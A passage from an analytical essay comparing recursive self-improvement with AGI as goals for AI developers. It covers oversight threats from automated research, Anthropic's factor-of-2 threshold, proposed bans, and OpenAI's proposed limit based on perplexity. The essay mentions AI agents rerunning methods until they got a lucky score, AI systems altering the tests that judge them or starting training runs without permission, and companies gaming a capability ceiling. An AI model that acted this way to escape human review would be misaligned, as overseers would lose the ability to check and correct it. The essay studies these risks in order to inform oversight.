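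That is expensive, but outsiders could run the AGI test on any model that a company sells. The RSI test needs a company's best model, a large amount of its computing power and its permission to publish the result. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The RSI question could therefore resolve as "no" even if a company had achieved RSI, because outsiders might not know. This is less of a problem for the AGI question, but there is more room to argue about what its result means.

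Neither question tests whether RSI leads to AGI. That requires a conditional forecast, like the one in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). In this pilot study, eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) estimated how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. To connect the two questions above in the same way, forecasters would estimate the chance that AGI arrives within two years of a "yes" on RSI, provided it had not arrived already. Patel would probably give a high number and Lambert a low one.

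Conditional forecasts are harder to learn from, because nobody can score them if the condition never occurs. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Even a correct forecast would not prove that RSI had caused AGI, since a single breakthrough in learning could produce both. Forecasters could partly address this by also estimating the chance of AGI over the same two years if the RSI trial failed. If that number were nearly as high, they would be treating RSI as an early sign of general ability rather than its cause.

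## What changes when companies and governments adopt each target

Some organisations have already made recursive self-improvement (RSI) their goal. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Sakana AI, a Japanese company that helped to develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, launched an RSI Lab in 2026 to build self-improving AI. A start-up called Recursive Superintelligence is named after the goal. OpenAI said in its September *Research acceleration* report that it had built an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

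Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that OpenAI defines the intern as handling well-defined work. To progress from an intern to a researcher, OpenAI will presumably need AI that can handle work nobody has defined in advance, the kind of work on which the agents in the shadow evaluations did worst. OpenAI also names both milestones after human jobs, so it still describes progress towards RSI by comparison with people.

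By September, Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development of new models. By "leading", Anthropic means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core business plan, because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Yet a few months earlier, Anthropic had said the most likely scenario was that AI would keep speeding up engineering while people stayed in control of model research.

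### What the goal rewards and what it may neglect

A laboratory that wants AI to do AI research has the most to gain from better coding, experiment design and automatic evaluation, because every later project uses them. Coding has improved especially fast. According to Anthropic, Claude Code solved 76 percent of open-ended coding problems, meaning those where the solution and the criteria for success were unclear, in May 2026, up from less than 20 percent in September 2025.

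A company that aims at AGI in the economic sense has to spread its effort more widely than one that aims at RSI. "Most economically valuable work" includes nursing a patient, calming a dispute between colleagues and repairing a boiler, and none of these skills contributes much to AI research. They are also hard to train, because a robot has to practice in real time and no program can quickly score whether a grieving customer felt understood. A company that cared only about RSI would have little reason to take on these difficulties.

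How much harm this neglect would do depends on whether improvements in AI research spread to other fields, which Patel and Lambert disagree about. If automated researchers soon found a way for AI to learn on the job, a few years without much work on robotics might hardly matter. The neglect is also more a prediction than an observation, since there seems to be no public comparison of how companies with the two goals spend their money. Whatever their research goal, companies that sell AI have customers who want other skills, which gives them a reason to work on those skills that a laboratory with no products lacks.

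### The safety case against pursuing RSI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He points out that AI works much faster than people, so research speeds up as AI does more of it. People then have less chance to check the work. In August, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of labour for every human workday. If a person can check a day of an agent's work in one hour, checking 3.1 days of it would take about three hours of each workday. At eight agent-days per human workday, checking would fill an eight-hour day. Beyond that, some of the work goes unchecked or other AI systems check it.

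The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Problem of Drift* (2026), which calls speed "the boring risk", argues that the loop can also pass errors from one model to the next. A model that writes the code, training data and tests for its successor can put the same fault into all three. If each generation adds five new faults and reviewers remove half of the inherited ones, the number settles at ten. If reviewers have time to remove only a fifth, it climbs towards 25. Less thorough review can therefore leave a much worse model even without a runaway process. A busy reviewer could miss faults like the one in Epoch AI's experiment, where agents kept rerunning useless methods until they got a lucky score.

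The third worry is that faster progress leaves less time to respond. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report covered models that existed on 15 July but was published on 5 November, 113 days later. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it used to make in seven months. Brinsa describes the delay between an internal advance and its disclosure as the period that determines whether oversight happens.

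Researchers outside the big companies disagree about how seriously to take the risks of RSI. The magazine Foom reported that the organisers of the first formal workshop on RSI, planned for the ICLR machine-learning conference in April 2026, expected more than 500 people. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the pursuit of RSI "unconscionable" and complained that researchers were treating it like an arcane mathematics problem. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, agreed that the workshop could emphasise safety more, but said that RSI was at an early stage and that they wanted to encourage a broad range of methods. That is a fair answer for a system that edits its own tools and takes two weeks to improve on a benchmark, but a weaker one for a company whose models already lead a quarter of its model research.

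Some people inside the companies accept part of the case against recursive self-improvement (RSI). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Aguirre and Kaplan both object to RSI without human oversight, but they disagree about whether a company can safely get close to it.

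### Two replies: automated safety research, and rivals

One reply is that AI can speed up safety research too. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and it disbanded the team the following year. Some safety work suits AI well. For example, if testers hide a fault in a model, they can automatically score whether an AI auditor finds it. But people most want to know how a model would behave in a situation unlike any test, and a test can't show that directly.

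Speeding up all research equally would not help either. Suppose that, at today's pace, dangerous systems are two years away and the methods to control them are five years away. If both kinds of research became ten times as fast, the dangerous systems would arrive in about ten weeks and the methods to control them in six months. The dangerous systems would still come first, and people would have less time to notice the problem. Automation makes things safer only if it speeds up safety research more than other research, or if companies use the time it saves to hold back new models until the safety work catches up.

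The other reply is that a less careful rival may get there first. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

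A company whose rivals really will not stop has a strong argument for pursuing RSI. But every company can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none slows down, even if all would prefer to. The argument is therefore a better reason for a binding agreement than for pursuing RSI. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic takes a similar position and is willing to slow down only if the whole industry does.

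### Co-improvement

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster propose a different goal in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). They regard self-improvement as dangerous and think it may take a long time to achieve fully. They would rather build AI that is good at doing research with people, at every stage from choosing a problem to running the experiments, so that both the people and the AI get better at research. They argue that this would be faster and safer than removing people from the research.

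Researchers would measure and train AI's skill at collaborating with people, much as they have measured and trained coding. They would score the human and the AI as a team, so an AI that explained a surprising result well enough for its partner to see the next experiment could help its team score higher than one that silently ran 50 experiments of its own. In METR's pilot, people with a newer model worked 1.8 times as fast as those with an older one. That is close to the kind of measurement needed, though the pilot tested a task that a computer could time.

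The claim about safety is more convincing than the claim about speed. As long as AI is bad at judging which experiments matter, a person who can judge probably makes the team faster, but that advantage may not last. For some years after Deep Blue, a strong chess player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but chess programs improved until the person added little or nothing. If AI research goes the same way, a company that keeps people in the loop will give up speed for oversight, and the argument about rivals will apply again. Weston and Foerster's proposal would still be reasonable, but somebody would have to make companies follow it.

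### Building RSI and watching for it

Governments and evaluators can treat RSI as the thing to watch without wanting anyone to build it, as the METR researchers do who study it to forecast AI progress. Most of the safety objections apply only to building RSI and are, if anything, reasons to watch it more closely.

The two activities are hard to keep apart in practice, because the companies building the systems hold nearly all the data. Publishing the data can also speed up the process people want to watch. Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's assessment, though its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. Testing whether AI can do an accountant's job doesn't carry this risk, because the result doesn't tell anyone how to build better AI.

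A benchmark of AI research skill can help a regulator judge how close a company is to automating its research, but the company can also use it to choose what to train its models to do next.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Several AI companies have written safety frameworks, voluntary policies that say which abilities should trigger stronger precautions. Automated AI research is one of the abilities they cover. Google DeepMind's framework emphasises misuse: someone might use a model that speeds up AI progress to obtain other powerful models unsafely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 and successive versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds in different ways:

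| Framework | What crosses the threshold | What it compares AI with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2025, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | A human assistant |
| OpenAI 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Human scientists, or the pace of 2024 |
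| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A junior employee |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI | An earlier rate of progress |

Anthropic's change is a small version of the move from AGI to RSI. A threshold based on a junior employee depends on which employee one has in mind and on what counts as the whole job. A threshold based on speed needs no such person. It also catches the case where AI greatly accelerates research that people still lead. METR had criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking exactly that possibility. (METR agreed that the risk at the time was very low, but thought that the report's evidence didn't establish it.)

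Cotra gives the two conditions in the July policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Within four months, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the factor of 2, even though it looks like the yes-or-no standard that a threshold needs.

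### Had Anthropic passed a factor of 2?

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up below 2, while the private version gave an estimate just below 2, with less certainty. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less confident in it than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

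METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because if the estimate were, say, 1.95 with an uncertainty of several tenths either way, the true value would be almost as likely to be above 2 as below it.

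Anthropic then changed its answer in two amendments to its prospectus. In early November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it wrote that it had met it. Anthropic had decided this "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before the second amendment, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

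Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Cotra, using METR's findings and the same policy, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Much of the disagreement comes from choices that the number 2 does not settle:

- **Observed or expected progress.** The policy accepts either one. A company that expects its next model to speed up research can declare the threshold met today, and a company that prefers to wait can say that it has observed nothing conclusive.
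- **The earlier rate.** Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. If Anthropic's models followed that pattern, progress 1.9 times as fast as in 2024 and 2025 would be about 3.6 times as fast as before April 2024. The words "fastest sustained rate" favour the later period. But engineers were already using AI tools by 2025, so part of that period may not count as "before AI contributed much".
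- **The cause.** METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which by itself would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is below 2 if AI has to account for the whole doubling, but enough if AI only has to be a plausible explanation.

Estimates of the speed-up also changed quickly. Mowshowitz notes that the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, published about six weeks before METR's report, put it at 1.5 times or more, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

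Crossing the line had smaller consequences than it might have had under Anthropic's original policy. According to Semafor, that policy would have required the company to stop training when a model reached a threshold, unless it could be certain that the model was safe. The current policy allows more flexible responses, which probably made it easier to admit that the line had been crossed. Anthropic can also rewrite the standard, and its policy page lists new versions that took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026.

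Still, the threshold required Anthropic to keep producing an estimate and gave METR a claim to check. It also appeared in a document for investors, where a false statement can have legal consequences. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Microsoft had dropped AGI from their contract before anyone had to decide whether it had been achieved.

### Proposed bans

A law needs a clearer line than a company policy does, because a court may have to apply it to someone who disagrees. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become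 law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress.

The Act has the same definitional problem as AGI. Superintelligence usually means AI far better than people at nearly everything, so someone has to decide which people, which tasks and how much better. A list of precursor traits avoids this problem by naming things an inspector can look for. But the list has to describe abilities that appear before superintelligence, and current systems may already have some of them, which explains Reason's headline.

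Casar's narrower ban requires a definition of "AI that builds better AI" rather than a comparison with people. Such AI is hard to define because a weak form of the loop is already running. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. If any contribution counted, AlphaEvolve's 1 percent reduction in Gemini's training time would too. Fortune reports that some companies use "RSI" for any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve it for full autonomy.

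If Congress banned any use of AI in training a better AI, every leading laboratory would be breaking the law, and so would a student who asked a chatbot to fix a training script. If it banned only research with no human involvement, a company could comply by having one employee click "approve" each morning. A group of Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 proposed a red line close to this second ban, that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and today's companies could all say they respect it.

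A workable law would need something in between, such as a limit on how much of the research may proceed without a person who understands it, or on how fast a company may improve its models. Either limit would revive the arguments over Anthropic's threshold, now with penalties attached. Inspectors would also need access to the kind of internal records that Anthropic redacted.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, is trying to find that middle ground. When it announced the project, which began with an $875,000 grant, it said there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. Krystal Jackson, who leads the work, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which set-ups call for stronger safeguards (Jackson, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*). The focus on set-ups is promising because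 an inspector can check whether an AI system is able to start a training run without permission, or change the tests that judge it, without having to measure the system's intelligence.

In its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the Institute for Security and Technology promises ways to monitor systems "that can modify their own behavior". Read literally, that phrase describes RSI in the narrow sense. A rule worded this way might miss the kind of automated research that Drexler described, in which no system modifies itself.

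### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a limit that depends on neither AGI nor RSI. In an essay of 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories agree on common limits and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI well enough. "We must establish a stopping point," he later told MIT Technology Review, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea, proposing a limit on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

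Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may be "beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The shared limits OpenAI calls for could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, and what would happen to a company that didn't.

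The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a text in short fragments and gives a probability to each possible next fragment. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the fragments that really came next, and there are *N* of them, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely options. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. In terms of perplexity, that is a fall from about 2.7 to 2.1.

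The difference looks small for such a large change in ability, so a limit would have to be precise to the second decimal place. But an advantage of perplexity is that it can keep falling long after an ordinary benchmark would have saturated. Kaplan also calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company could therefore predict that a model was going to reach a limit.

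In a reply on 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 sets out the objections in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

His first objection is that loss does not capture anything a model later gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was the more capable model.

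Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. Because it is used as a ceiling, companies benefit from appearing less capable than they are. A company could adjust how it trains a model to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Most benchmarks have the opposite problem, since developers want high scores on them.

Finally, a cap on pretraining alone would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is probably the most serious objection, because the cap could make AI more dangerous even if everyone obeyed it. The objection applies less to Pachocki's full proposal, which would combine loss with other measurements.

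The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan considers the companies' scales incomparable because each company tests its models on its own code. A shared secret test would help, but differences in how companies cut text into fragments would still distort the comparison. If one company's fragments are twice as long, its loss per fragment will be about twice as high for an equally good model. Measuring loss per character would correct for this.

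### Whether perplexity avoids the human baseline

Perplexity can rank pretrained models without a human score, but it can't show how much smarter than people any of them is. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a fairly small version of GPT-3. On this measure, AI passed human ability years ago, when it was still plainly worse than people at most intellectual work.

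Altman and Brockman want a limit relative to people, so they need a way to translate a model's loss into an ability that people recognise. OpenAI's marker of 0.76, for example, gets its meaning from mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. That compares AI with people, but in a field where AI is unusually strong. A model with the same loss could be weaker in other fields, or much stronger after more reinforcement learning.

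Kaplan's alternatives have some of the same difficulties. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's factor of 2 is based on the last of these. To set a shared limit on it, the industry would need to agree on an earlier rate of progress to compare against and on how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

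The first limit in OpenAI's proposal would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Like definitions of AGI, it relies on a human standard, which will vary with the people and the tools they have. But the standard is easier to defend here. Critics such as LeCun object to using human ability to measure how *general* an intelligence is, whereas this limit concerns whether particular people can follow what a particular system is doing, which can't be determined without testing the people too.
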